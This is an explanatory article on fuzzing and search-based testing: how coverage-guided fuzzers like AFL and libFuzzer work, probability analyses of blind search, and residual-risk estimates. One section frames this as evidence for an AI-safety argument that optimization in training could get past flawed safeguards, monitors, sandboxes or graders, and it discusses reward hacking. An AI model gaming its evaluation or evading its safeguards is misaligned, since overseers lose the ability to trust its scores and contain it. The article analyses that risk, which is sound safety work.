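# Fuzzing and search-based software testing as evidence that blind search finds flaws

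## What fuzzing is and what it is taken to prove

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, means automatically running a computer program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Many of the inputs are ordinary ones with some damage, such as an image file with a few bytes changed or a network message whose stated length is wrong. Software companies and open-source projects use fuzzing mostly to look for security holes, usually in programs that read data from strangers, such as web browsers and PDF readers. According to *Fuzzing*, a review article from Microsoft Research (Godefroid, 2020), Windows supports over 360 file formats and has millions of lines of code just to handle them. Most such code is in C or C++, which leave it to the programmer to keep each piece of data inside the memory set aside for it. A mistake can let a stranger's file overwrite memory that it should never touch.

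The word "fuzz" dates from 1988, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin assigned a class project on feeding random characters to Unix utilities. He and his colleagues published the results in 1990. Search-based software testing, which generates tests with an optimization method such as a genetic algorithm, developed in software-engineering research. Godefroid considers AFL, an influential modern fuzzer, related to it.

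### One input, from harness to crash report

The manual for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler, contains a small example of code that fails if and only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!".

A programmer must first write a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test. In libFuzzer, the harness is a function that accepts an array of bytes. In the toy example, the harness and the code under test are the same few lines. They compare the first byte with "H", then the second with "I", then the third with "!", and if all three match, they execute an instruction that kills the process. The programmer compiles this code together with libFuzzer and runs the result. A fuzzer normally makes new inputs from a folder of stored ones, called the seed corpus, but here the folder is empty.

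libFuzzer then produces short strings of bytes and passes them to the harness one after another, while counters in the compiled code record which parts of it have executed. At the 144th input the log shows a part that no earlier input had reached, and the same happens at the 157th, the 1,345th and the 1,696th. libFuzzer stores each of these inputs and makes later ones by altering what it has stored. The input that ends the run came from a stored one by two alterations, a copied fragment and one changed byte. All three comparisons succeed and the process dies. libFuzzer writes the three bytes to a file whose name begins with "crash" and prints a report with the kind of failure, the alterations that led to it and the input itself. A developer can run the program on that file again and watch it fail.

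A fuzzer needs an oracle, which decides without human inspection whether each run failed. In the toy example, the oracle is the operating system's signal that a process has died. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the standard rule, under which any run that ends in a fatal signal counts as a failure. The rule is easy to apply because the operating system already supplies the signal, but it misses errors that don't kill the process. If an overflow replaces one valid memory address with another, the program may run to completion and return a wrong result.

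Sanitizers close part of that gap. They are checks compiled into the program that turn silent memory or arithmetic errors into visible crashes. The best known, AddressSanitizer, tests whether a memory address is valid before the program uses it. Manès and colleagues report an average slowdown of 73% and note that AddressSanitizer catches many but not all unsafe memory accesses.

Google's *Finding Heartbleed*, a tutorial, goes through the same steps on real software. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web, and it let strangers read secrets out of a server's memory. The tutorial has the reader compile an old version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, link it to a ready-made harness and start the fuzzer. Before long the log shows a "heap-buffer-overflow", in this case a read past the end of a block of memory. A server without the sanitizer would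 usually have carried on after such a read as if nothing had happened, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes could have triggered Heartbleed many times and recorded nothing. (Google wrote the tutorial when everyone already knew about the flaw, and supplies a harness that drives the right part of the library. It is a good illustration of how the parts fit together and a poor guide to how hard Heartbleed was to find.)

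Fuzzing produces evidence of a bug, an error in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it to run the attacker's own code, steal information or crash the program. Most fuzzers report bugs without producing exploits. Somebody then has to do what Manès and colleagues call triage, which means discarding crashes that share a cause, ranking the rest and cutting each input down to the part that matters. Godefroid writes that fuzzing produces no false alarms, since every report comes with an input that reproduces the failure. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating this work, warns that a poor harness can cause spurious crashes by misusing the code it calls. These claims are compatible, because a crash can be real even when the fault lies with the harness. A count of crashes does not measure break-ins, and published totals for fuzzing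 campaigns are usually counts of bugs or of vulnerabilities.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzing

Fuzzers differ in how much they use of the program's internal workings. A black-box fuzzer uses no knowledge of the program and observes only its output. Godefroid gives an eleven-line example. It takes a well-formed seed, overwrites a few randomly chosen bytes with random values, runs the program on the result and reports any crash. The only subtle part is a cap of about one altered byte per thousand. If the fuzzer altered every byte, the program would reject the input at the first check, and the fuzzer would never test the code after it.

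Grey-box fuzzers, such as libFuzzer, also use information from inside each run that is quick to collect. Most often this is coverage, which is the share of the program's code, or of the jumps between its parts, that the runs so far have executed. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them.

White-box fuzzers analyse the code itself. Godefroid gives the example of a function that takes a 32-bit number x, adds 3, and fails if the answer is 13. A random guess at x has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of triggering the failure. A white-box fuzzer runs the function once on an arbitrary value such as 0 and records the condition that avoided the failure, x + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses the condition and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations. The solver returns x = 10, and the next run fails.

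Coverage feedback alone would help little with that function. The comparison succeeds or fails as a whole, so a partly correct input reaches no new code and isn't added to the corpus. The "HI!" code tests one byte at a time, so each correct byte reaches new code, which the fuzzer can count as progress.

White-box analysis slows fuzzing down, because the tool has to track what the program's instructions do to the input. Even so, Godefroid, who helped to build Microsoft's white-box fuzzer SAGE, reports that it found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7, although it typically ran after the other tools. Manès and colleagues say they used their own judgement to sort the tools into types, because some black-box fuzzers collect a little information about their runs and white-box ones often approximate.

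### In what sense the search is blind

A search is blind, as the term is used here, if it uses no model of what the program or its rules mean. libFuzzer, for example, tests a video decoder and a tax calculator in the same way, by feeding in bytes and recording coverage and crashes. A blind search may use feedback from each try, so coverage-guided fuzzers are blind. A black-box fuzzer that ignores its earlier results is also unguided, meaning each try is independent of the last. White-box fuzzers such as SAGE fit this definition poorly because they work out what a program's instructions do, although they have no access to its purpose. A success for SAGE is therefore weaker support for a claim about blind search than a success for libFuzzer.

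"Blind" describes only the search, and the people who set it up contribute a good deal. Manès and colleagues call preparing a harness "largely manual in practice". Whoever writes the harness decides which part of the program the inputs reach and in what form.

People also choose the oracle, which determines the kinds of failure the search can detect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of web browsers, observes that most fuzzers rely on memory sanitizers, which cannot detect logic bugs. If a shop's checkout code applies the same discount twice, it causes no memory error, so such a fuzzer would count the run as a pass every time it produced the input that triggers the bug. Differential testing can get around this by running the same input through several programs that should agree and counting any disagreement as a failure, but someone has to supply the second program.

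The seeds are a less obvious contribution. A camera photograph used as a seed already has the header, size fields and internal pointers of a valid image in the right places. The fuzzer doesn't have to discover that structure, and damaging one size field may be enough to expose a missing check. Godefroid says the effectiveness of random black-box fuzzing "crucially depends" on a diverse set of well-formed seeds. Some users go further and write a grammar of the input format, which the fuzzer uses to build its inputs. Godefroid says this reaches corner cases that random fuzzing would never cover in practice, but that writing the grammar is laborious and error-prone.

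*Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers that involve people in fuzzing. It reports that most current frameworks use experts only to set up the process and sort the results. The automated search between those steps, it adds, tends to stall on inputs that must satisfy rules of meaning, such as consistency between one message and the next, and on failures that occur only when several conditions are met at once. So when a fuzzing campaign succeeds, some of the credit may belong to the people who set it up rather than to the search, and how much will vary between campaigns.

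### The argument in three claims

Some writers on AI safety have taken the success of fuzzing as evidence about AI systems. Their argument is roughly that random changes to a file, made by a tool that doesn't understand what the file is for, break code that skilled engineers wrote and reviewed. AI developers train their systems by optimization, which makes very many attempts and reinforces whatever raises a score. Given enough attempts, they conclude, such a process could get past flawed measures meant to contain or judge it, without cleverness or ill will.

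That is three claims, and they can be true or false separately.

1. The prevalence claim: flaws are common even in systems that competent people have reviewed.
2. The search claim: blind search finds those flaws.
3. The transfer claim: the same will happen when optimization acts on AI safeguards and on evaluation code.

Here, a safeguard is any measure meant to keep an AI system's behaviour within limits, such as a filter on its answers, a monitor or an isolated environment. Evaluation code is the tests, graders and scoring scripts that measure how well the system did.

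The natural evidence for the prevalence claim is the record of how many errors have been found in deployed software that had already passed review, and how long they had been there. Godefroid states the claim briefly, saying that fuzzing finds vulnerabilities "often missed by static program analysis and manual code inspection". The significance of a thousand bugs depends on whether they are in a small library or an operating system, and on whether anyone could exploit them.

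The same record is relevant to the search claim but cannot settle it, because it leaves out the flaws that fuzzers missed. If the share of inputs that trigger a flaw is known, researchers can use probability theory to calculate how many tries an unguided search should need, then examine how feedback changes that number. In controlled experiments, they run fuzzers on programs with known bugs and count how many the fuzzers find and miss. They can also compare fuzzers with searchers that use understanding, whether human auditors or language models. Any flaw these searchers find in code after years of fuzzing is one that blind search had the chance to find but missed.

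The transfer claim is an inference from ordinary programs to another kind of system, so evidence about ordinary programs is relevant only as far as the two are alike. The isolation boundary around an AI agent, meaning the kernel, hypervisor or sandbox that keeps one program from affecting the rest of a machine, is software that people already fuzz, and scoring scripts are software too. A monitor that is another language model, or a person reading transcripts, is less similar because it has no memory errors for a sanitizer to catch.

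According to Godefroid, fuzzing tests must run automatically, each should take a few seconds at most, and the program must return to its starting state after every try. Beyond these conditions, fuzzing needs an oracle that recognizes success. Whether an AI system in training or in use meets such conditions is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one safeguard to the next.

Recorded cases of reward hacking, where a system got a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend, are also direct evidence that blind search finds flaws, but only when the search was blind. A simple evolutionary program that stumbles on a loophole is an example of blind search. A language model that reads the grading script and works out how to satisfy it has used a model of what the rules mean. Its success would show that the grader was flawed, but not that blind search would have found the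 flaw.

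## How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The usual model for this kind of tool is AFL, short for American Fuzzy Lop, which is a breed of rabbit. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher, released it in 2013 and announced it to a security mailing list the next year in *(kind of) new tool* (2014). AFL++'s *Technical Details* is a copy of the white paper in which he explained the design. AFL++ is a later version that other developers maintain, and Zalewski's own page for AFL now points readers to it. The AFL++ developers label the white paper outdated, but the basic loop is still this:

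1. Compile the program with extra instructions that record which parts of it execute.
2. Put the seed inputs in a queue.
3. Take an input from the queue and make many altered copies of it.
4. Run the program on each copy. If it crashes, save the copy for a person to inspect.
5. If the run made a jump between two pieces of code that no earlier run had made, or made a known jump a clearly different number of times, add the copy to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
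6. Go back to step 3 and continue until somebody stops the process.

Without step 5 this would be a black-box fuzzer.

### Recording a run

A compiled program consists of basic blocks, stretches of instructions that run from beginning to end without branching. When AFL compiles the program, it gives each block a random number and adds instructions that run whenever the program reaches that block. These instructions combine the block's number with the previous block's number using exclusive or, then add one to the counter at the resulting position in a table of 65,536 small counters. Exclusive or gives the same result in either order, so AFL first shifts the previous block's number by one bit to distinguish a jump from A to B from a jump from B to A.

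The table therefore records jumps, which carry more information than a list of visited blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but only the second jumps from B to D. Zalewski chose to record jumps because he held that vulnerabilities are more often associated with unexpected transitions than with merely reaching a new block.

Two jumps can share a counter, so the fuzzer may mistake a new jump for an old one. The AFL++ white paper gives the share of colliding jumps as 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branch points, 7% for one with 10,000 and 30% for one with 50,000. Zalewski accepted these collisions because such a small table fits in the processor's fast memory and the fuzzer can check it in microseconds. Newer compilers can give every branch its own number, which makes the combining step unnecessary, as a developer explains in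 *Coverage bitmap* (2026).

AFL also sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It therefore ignores the difference between 47 and 48 runs of a loop, but treats code that runs twice instead of once as new. *MapDensity.md*, a document in AFL++'s source code, lists the same buckets. If AFL treated every distinct sequence of jumps as new, one loop could fill the queue with inputs that differ only in how many times the loop runs.

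### Choosing and altering inputs

For most programs the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, and AFL prioritises some of them. For each recorded jump, it looks for a small, fast input that makes that jump, then selects a favoured set of these inputs that together cover every jump. While any favoured inputs are still waiting to be worked on, it skips 99% of the others. It also trims stored files by deleting blocks of data whose removal doesn't change the record of jumps. A random change to a shorter file is more likely to hit something that affects the program.

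In the blog post *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), Zalewski reported how many new paths each type of alteration finds. AFL begins with systematic changes. Flipping each bit of a file in turn finds about 70 new paths per million generated inputs. Flipping two adjacent bits finds about another 20 per million, and flipping whole bytes about another 30. Adding or subtracting numbers up to 35 finds another 2 to 8. AFL then overwrites parts of the file with about two dozen integers that often cause trouble in ordinary code, such as −1, 256 and the largest value that fits in the space. This finds another 2 to 5.

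When the systematic changes run out, AFL makes random combinations of up to 64 changes at once, including deleting and duplicating blocks. This stage usually finds at least as many new paths as all the systematic stages together. As a last resort, AFL splices two stored files at a random point and alters the result, which finds roughly 20% more paths.

Even the most productive systematic step finds nothing new in about 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. Zalewski calls the alterations "nominally blind", because AFL mostly does not predict how a change will affect the program. The list of troublesome integers is a partial exception, because it draws on a programmer's experience of where programs in general go wrong, though it contains no information about the program under test.

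To see how much the feedback contributes, Zalewski ran AFL on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of edits to text files. He started from a dummy text file and varied only the rule for keeping inputs. The run without feedback had about as many cycles as the others.

| Rule for keeping an input | Blocks reached | Jumps reached |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 228 | 265 |
| New block | 855 | 1,130 |
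| New jump | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New jump or new count (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

In a second experiment he started from a valid list of edits and allowed only the simple systematic changes. The search without feedback reached 1,101 blocks and AFL's rule reached 1,452, a much smaller gap than in the first experiment. Starting from a good seed probably reduced the need for feedback, but the two experiments are hard to compare because the allowed changes also differed. He reports crashes only for the second experiment, which produced one, under AFL's rule. These results come from the tool's author, cover a single program, and measure code reached rather than bugs found.

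Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and evolved it toward higher coverage. In Zalewski's tests, described in the white paper, this worked hardly better than fuzzing without feedback. AFL adds new inputs to its queue without discarding the old ones, so it can explore features of a file format that could never occur together in one file.

### The "bad!" program

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) uses a tiny program to show why feedback helps so much. Like the "HI!" code in libFuzzer's manual, the program compares the input's characters in order, in this case with "b", "a", "d" and "!". It stops at the first mismatch and crashes only when all four match.

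If the search is unguided, every try is a fresh string of four random characters. Each character has 256 possible values, so a try succeeds with probability p = 1/256⁴. The expected number of tries, E, includes the first try, which always happens. With probability 1 − p that try fails, and the search is back where it started, with E more tries expected. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296, or about 4.3 billion.

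Suppose instead that the fuzzer alters a stored input by putting a random character at one of the four positions, also chosen at random. If the stored input is "bad?", the fuzzer has to pick the last position (one chance in 4) and the right character (one chance in 256), which should take 1,024 tries on average. Böhme gives this example in a talk on It Will Never Work in Theory, a site about software-engineering research, and admits that he "cheated a little bit" by starting from such a good seed. Coverage feedback lets the fuzzer produce that seed itself.

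It starts with a random string, which almost certainly doesn't begin with "b". The chance of changing the first character to "b" is again 1 in 1,024. When that happens, the program goes on to its second check, the fuzzer records a new jump, and it stores the string. There are now two stored strings, and only the new one is a single change away from further progress. If the fuzzer picks between them at random, half its tries go to the wrong one, so finding the "a" should take 2 × 1,024 tries. With three stored strings the "d" should take 3 × 1,024, and with four the "!" should take 4 × 1,024. The total is

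1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240.

If the fuzzer always works on the newest string, each step takes 1,024 tries and the total falls to 4,096. This calculation leaves out a few unlikely shortcuts, such as a starting string that already has an "a" in second place. On Böhme's computer, the unguided search takes about 6.3 seconds, the search with feedback takes 150 microseconds, and the search that always works on the newest string takes 55 microseconds.

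The unguided search must get all four characters right in the same try, which takes 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 tries on average. With feedback, the fuzzer keeps each correct character it finds. Slides by Zero Day Engineering, a security-training company, describe this as setting the probability of passing that branch to 1. The fuzzer can then search for each character separately, so the numbers of tries add instead of multiplying. The advantage grows quickly with the length of the word. For eight characters checked in the same way, the unguided search would take 256⁸ tries on average, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would require more than 800 years at the speed of Böhme's computer. A fuzzer that always altered the newest string would take an average of 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 tries.

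This feedback depends on how the programmer arranged the checks. SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes, includes a version that crashes on the same word but doesn't nest the checks. It compares each character separately, adds one to a total for each match, and fails if the total is above three. If the fuzzer has already stored one string with "b" in first place and another with "a" in second place, a string that starts with "ba" makes no jump that wasn't in one of those two. Under AFL's rule the fuzzer discards the new string, although it is closer to the crash than either. The program still fails on exactly one string in 4.3 billion, but the fuzzer has lost most of the feedback that would guide it to that string.

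### Which stored input to alter next

The gap between 10,240 and 4,096 tries comes entirely from the choice of stored input. Fuzzers make this choice with a power schedule, which The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* defines as a rule for distributing fuzzing time among the seeds. AFL's original rule gives a seed about the same number of tries each time AFL picks it. If that number were 65,536, AFL would need about 262,000 tries to crash the "bad!" program, because it would keep altering each string long after it had produced the next one.

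A related problem in real programs is that a fuzzer's inputs are spread unevenly across paths. Böhme and colleagues ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a utility that lists the symbols in a compiled file. About 30% of the paths AFL found were each taken by only one input, while another 10% were each taken by between 1,000 and 100,000. The busiest paths are often the ones that reject invalid files, because random changes to a valid image usually make it invalid, and random changes to an invalid image almost never make it valid.

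Their modified version, AFLFast, therefore gives more tries to seeds whose paths few inputs have taken. It gives each seed a few tries at first and raises the number exponentially each time it picks that seed again. In 24-hour runs on GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs, it exposed six previously unreported vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL and three more that AFL missed. Böhme and colleagues claim only a gain in speed. AFLFast alters inputs in the same ways as AFL, so they expect AFL to find the other three too, given more time. AFL++ now includes AFLFast's schedules, and libFuzzer also gives more weight to inputs that exercise rarely reached parts of a program. New vulnerabilities still get harder to find, even with a better schedule or more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020) found that exponentially more inputs per minute bring only linearly more vulnerabilities.

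### JPEG images from the word "hello"

In November 2014 Zalewski published *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air*, a demonstration on a real file format. He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" as the seed for fuzzing djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. djpeg rejected the file immediately because a JPEG has to begin with the bytes 255 and 216.

Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried 255 as the first byte. djpeg still rejected the file but executed slightly different code, so AFL stored the file. AFL soon changed that file's second byte to 216, and djpeg gave a different error message, that the file had ended too early. Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, the stored files gradually acquired the tables and markers that a decoder needs. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, djpeg accepted one of them, a blank grey image 3 pixels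 wide and 784 pixels tall. AFL then used it as a seed and quickly produced more varied images.

AFL had no description of the JPEG format, but djpeg has to check each piece of a file's structure before using it, and it runs different code when a check succeeds. That let AFL recover the format one check at a time, much as it would find "bad!". So feedback can sometimes supply the structure that people otherwise provide through seeds. Zalewski calls the experiment extreme and "not necessarily a very practical one", and a developer testing an image decoder would do better to start with some images. But the experiment needed no special preparation, and he reports similar results with other programs, including valid scripts for the command interpreter bash and GIF images for a GIF library.

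### Comparisons with fixed values

In the same post, Zalewski writes that AFL is less likely to produce PNG images, or any but trivial web pages, from a word like "hello". The obstacle is a check that compares many bytes at once, as in Godefroid's example with the 32-bit number. Coverage feedback can't break such a check into steps. Zalewski gives the example of a program that continues only if a field in the file equals the fourteen characters "h4ck3d by p1gZ". Random guessing would take 256¹⁴ tries on average, roughly 5 × 10³³.

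One way around this is to supply the required values directly. The manual for AFL describes an optional dictionary, a file of keywords and fixed headers that the fuzzer inserts into its inputs. AFL can also detect some of these tokens itself. If changing any one of several consecutive bytes has the same effect on the program's path, the program is probably comparing the whole sequence with a fixed value, so AFL copies the sequence for use elsewhere. This only works for tokens that already appear in a stored input.

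Later tools read the value from the running program. AFL++'s CmpLog mode records both sides of each comparison. If one side matches some bytes of the input, the fuzzer can replace them with the other side, and the fourteen-character password may then take only a few tries. libFuzzer's "value profile" option treats some new values in a comparison as new coverage, so a closer match can count as progress. Search-based testing has a similar measure, branch distance. Neither method uses any knowledge of what a password is for, so the search is still blind in the sense used here. Both work less well when the program transforms the input before comparing it, for instance by computing a checksum. The GitHub Security Lab post *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* recommends removing checksums from the code before fuzzing.

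### Flaws that coverage doesn't register

The same post describes a bug that the fuzzer missed. A function in a small web server divides a number by 4,312 minus a "padding" value that the client sends, so a padding of exactly 4,312 makes the program divide by zero and crash. The fuzzer had executed this function 1,910 times without finding the bug, and the coverage report would have listed the line as fully tested.

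If the padding field is 32 bits wide, 1,910 random values would have had about one chance in two million of including 4,312. More runs would not have brought the fuzzer closer to 4,312, as they did with "bad!", because a padding of 4,311 takes the program along the same path as a padding of 7. The search for this bug is therefore unguided. At a thousand runs a second, each with a new random padding, it would take about fifty days on average.

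CmpLog wouldn't help, because the program never compares the padding with anything. libFuzzer's value profile could help if the developer also compiles the program to record the numbers used in divisions. GitHub's researcher prefers to add code that sends different ranges of a variable down different paths, so that ordinary coverage feedback applies to its value. Doing this for every variable would create far too many paths, so someone has to choose the variables that an outsider controls and that feed into a risky operation. According to the post, this choice depends mostly on experience.

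Jump coverage also leaves out most of the order in which things happen. The post describes a program made of plugins that all read and change the same data. Running them in a different order can leave that data in a very different state, but if the set of jumps is identical, the fuzzer discards the input that produced the new state. AFL++ has options that record each jump together with the few locations before it, or with the functions active at the time. These options catch more such cases but create many more combinations to explore.

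A fuzzer also misses some bugs because it depends on short, fast runs. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte, while a bug in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, requires an input of more than two gigabytes. AFL also stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual. Zalewski chose this limit because he found that 1% more coverage wasn't worth running a hundred times slower. Some bugs can only be triggered by a slow run. Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, had a counter that would return to zero after about 4.3 billion increments, after which the program could use memory it had already released. Kevin Backhouse of GitHub wrote a file that takes 12 hours to trigger the bug, while typical fuzzers, according to the post, allow each run between 1 and 10 milliseconds. The post recommends looking for such bugs by other means, including having a person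 read the code.

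## What probability theory says about search without understanding

An unguided search draws each input afresh, so its prospects depend on a single number, the probability p that one try triggers the flaw. On average the first hit takes 1/p tries. The chance of missing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a flaw that one input in a million triggers, this gives:

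| Tries | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If each independent try has probability p of hitting a flaw, the chance of hitting it at least once in n tries is roughly n × p as long as n is far below 1/p, so doubling the tries doubles the chance. Raising the chance from 5% to 95% takes about sixty times as many tries. A fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second makes 86.4 million tries in a day. In that time it will almost certainly hit a flaw if p is one in a million. The chance is 58% if p is one in 100 million, and less than 1% if p is one in ten billion.

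A flaw's p has little to do with how subtle it looks to a reviewer. A mistake that takes an expert a week to understand may have a high p if any damaged length field triggers it, while a plain division by zero may have a low p if only one exact value triggers it. p also depends on how the tester generates inputs. Coverage feedback raises p during the campaign, as it did with the "bad!" program, so the formulas fit a grey-box fuzzer only between one stored input and the next. They apply to any series of independent tries, including episodes of AI training, if someone can estimate p.

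### When random testing beats a perfect method

Random testing wastes tries on inputs that repeat what earlier ones did. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compared it with an ideal method that never repeats itself. They divide the possible inputs into k parts. Within each part, either every input triggers the same error or no input triggers any. The ideal method tests one input from each part, in random order, so it eventually finds every error. No real tool has this division to work from. The ideal method's only disadvantage is that it must analyse the program, which makes each of its tests take c times as long as a random one.

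Progress here means the share x of all possible inputs that lie in parts already tested, which Böhme and Paul call the degree of confidence. Suppose there are 100 parts of equal size and c is 2, so each systematic test takes as long as two random tests. In the time 80 random tests take, the systematic method tests 40 parts and random testing reaches about 55. After 160 random tests, both methods have tested 80 parts. After 200, the systematic method has tested all 100 and random testing about 87.

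For parts of any size, the systematic method can be the first to reach x only if

c ≤ 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718.

With x = 90% the limit is 4.09. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds, however large the program is.

The bound comes from comparing how long the two methods take to reach x. After n random tests, a part containing a share p of the inputs is still untested with probability about e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it adds p · e⁻ⁿᵖ to the expected untested share. That product is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), because the tests have probably hit any larger part and a smaller part adds little. The k parts therefore add at most k/(en) in total, so random testing reaches x after at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic method has to test about xk parts, which takes cxk units of time. Setting the two times equal cancels k and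 gives the bound.

In simulations, the systematic method often had to be considerably faster than the bound requires. For example, if one part holds 95% of the inputs, the first random test will probably be enough to reach 90% confidence. This kind of confidence is a poor measure of security, because the flaw an attacker uses may lie in the other 5%.

Whether random or systematic testing finds errors faster depends on how rare the errors are. In an example from Böhme's talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, a program crashes on the input "bad!". Random testing finds the crash in 6.3 seconds. A systematic tool needs about three inputs, so it is faster only if it takes less than 2.1 seconds on each. If the crash required an eight-character word, the tool could take 160 years on each input and still be faster. Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random testing and switching to the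 systematic method once that is likely to discover more per unit of time. In their 24,000 simulation experiments, this combination performed at least about as well as the better of the two methods.

### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

Random search is easy to speed up, because many machines can try inputs at once. Böhme and Falk examined how much extra machines help, using over four CPU-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 open-source programs. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and 25 came from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. They fuzzed six more with AFL for at least four days each. They simulated the extra machines by counting whatever one machine found in 64 minutes as what 64 machines would find in one minute. This assumes that the machines share every stored input instantly and without overhead,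 which makes the results optimistic.

Adding machines finds the same flaws proportionally faster. With 512 machines, the time needed to crash the same 166 OSS-Fuzz campaigns falls from almost six hours to under a minute, though the rescaling guarantees this result because it divides every time by the number of machines. But each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed for each additional one grows exponentially. In the Google test suite, a straight line through the number of additional vulnerabilities, plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines, explained over 97% of the variation. Some AFL results were worse than the law predicts. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did.

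This pattern would follow if the probabilities of the flaws were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many flaws between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Suppose there are ten flaws for every factor of ten. After n tries, the search has found nearly all the flaws with probabilities well above 1/n and missed nearly all those with probabilities well below it. In a million tries, the search therefore finds about 60 flaws. Finding the next ten takes ten million tries in total, and finding the ten after those takes 100 million.

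In symbols, let K be the number of flaws for each factor of e in p, and S(n) the expected number found in n tries. The gain from doubling the tries is

S(2n) − S(n) = K ∫ (e⁻ⁿᵖ − e⁻²ⁿᵖ) dp/p = K ln 2,

where the integral runs over all values of p. The result does not depend on n. With ten flaws per factor of ten, K is about 4.3, so every doubling brings about three new flaws, whether it is from 1,000 tries to 2,000 or from a billion to two billion.

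The law fails if only one flaw is left or if all flaws are equally likely. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 flaws spread over 32 doublings and got a nearly straight line, but they stress that this is not a proof. They think real flaws are spread this way because the measured curves look like the simulated ones, so the explanation has little independent support. Most of the curves also stop between 8 and 256 machines.

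Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with an imaginary case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new, then uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as this enlarged fleet would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding another. Their law implies a chance of roughly 50%, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. A 15% chance would fit if the hundredfold increase had found only one bug.

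The law describes a fixed fuzzer. Practitioners who commented on the paper pointed out that better mutations and feedback can reduce the computation needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude, because they change its p. Böhme and Falk agree that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the remedy is a smarter fuzzer. They also conclude that fuzzing everything for a short time is worthwhile, because a fuzzer finds most of the vulnerabilities in previously unfuzzed code with relatively few resources.

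### Residual risk after a campaign that found nothing

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose black-box fuzzer is used in certifying medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing to do or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and the company told him that staff decided when to stop mostly from experience. He proposes instead to estimate the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals something new.

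The method comes from ecology, where researchers sampling insects in a rainforest want to know the chance that the next insect belongs to a species they haven't yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new species is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has shown.

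To see why this works, we can set aside one of the n inputs at random and ask whether any other input shares its species. If none does, the input would have been new. This is true of f₁ inputs, so the chance is f₁/n.

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs without a failure and has seen 20 paths exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next input shows something new is 20/10,000,000, or two in a million. If a failure counts as a species of its own, an input that exposes one also shows something new, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The true chance may be much lower, because most new paths are harmless.

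The limit applies to one input, and fuzzers try many. At 1,000 inputs a second, a chance of two in a million per input would produce about 170 discoveries in a day if it stayed constant. The chance falls as the search continues, but the fuzzer in this example has clearly not finished.

The formula assumes that the fuzzer draws its inputs the same way throughout, but AFL changes its inputs in response to what it finds. Böhme tested the method on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of AFL fuzzing and found that its bias was reasonably low and shrank as the campaigns went on. The estimate also covers only failures that the oracle detects.

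An attacker who chooses inputs differently from the fuzzer is a more serious problem. The web server bug, for example, needs a padding of exactly 4,312. A fuzzer that fills the field with random 32-bit values has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug with each input, and a residual risk estimate near that figure would be correct for this fuzzer. An attacker who has read the code sends 4,312 and succeeds on the first try. Residual risk is an average over inputs, weighted by how often the fuzzer produces each one, and the attacker sends them with different frequencies. Even a second blind fuzzer with different seeds would have its own residual risk.

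Some researchers doubt that such statistics are useful at all. In 1992 John Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical systems behave continuously, but that software does not, so a passed test is little evidence about untested inputs. Böhme answers that his estimators don't need continuity. They depend only on how often new behaviour has appeared, and require no assumptions about how many behaviours exist or how likely each one is.

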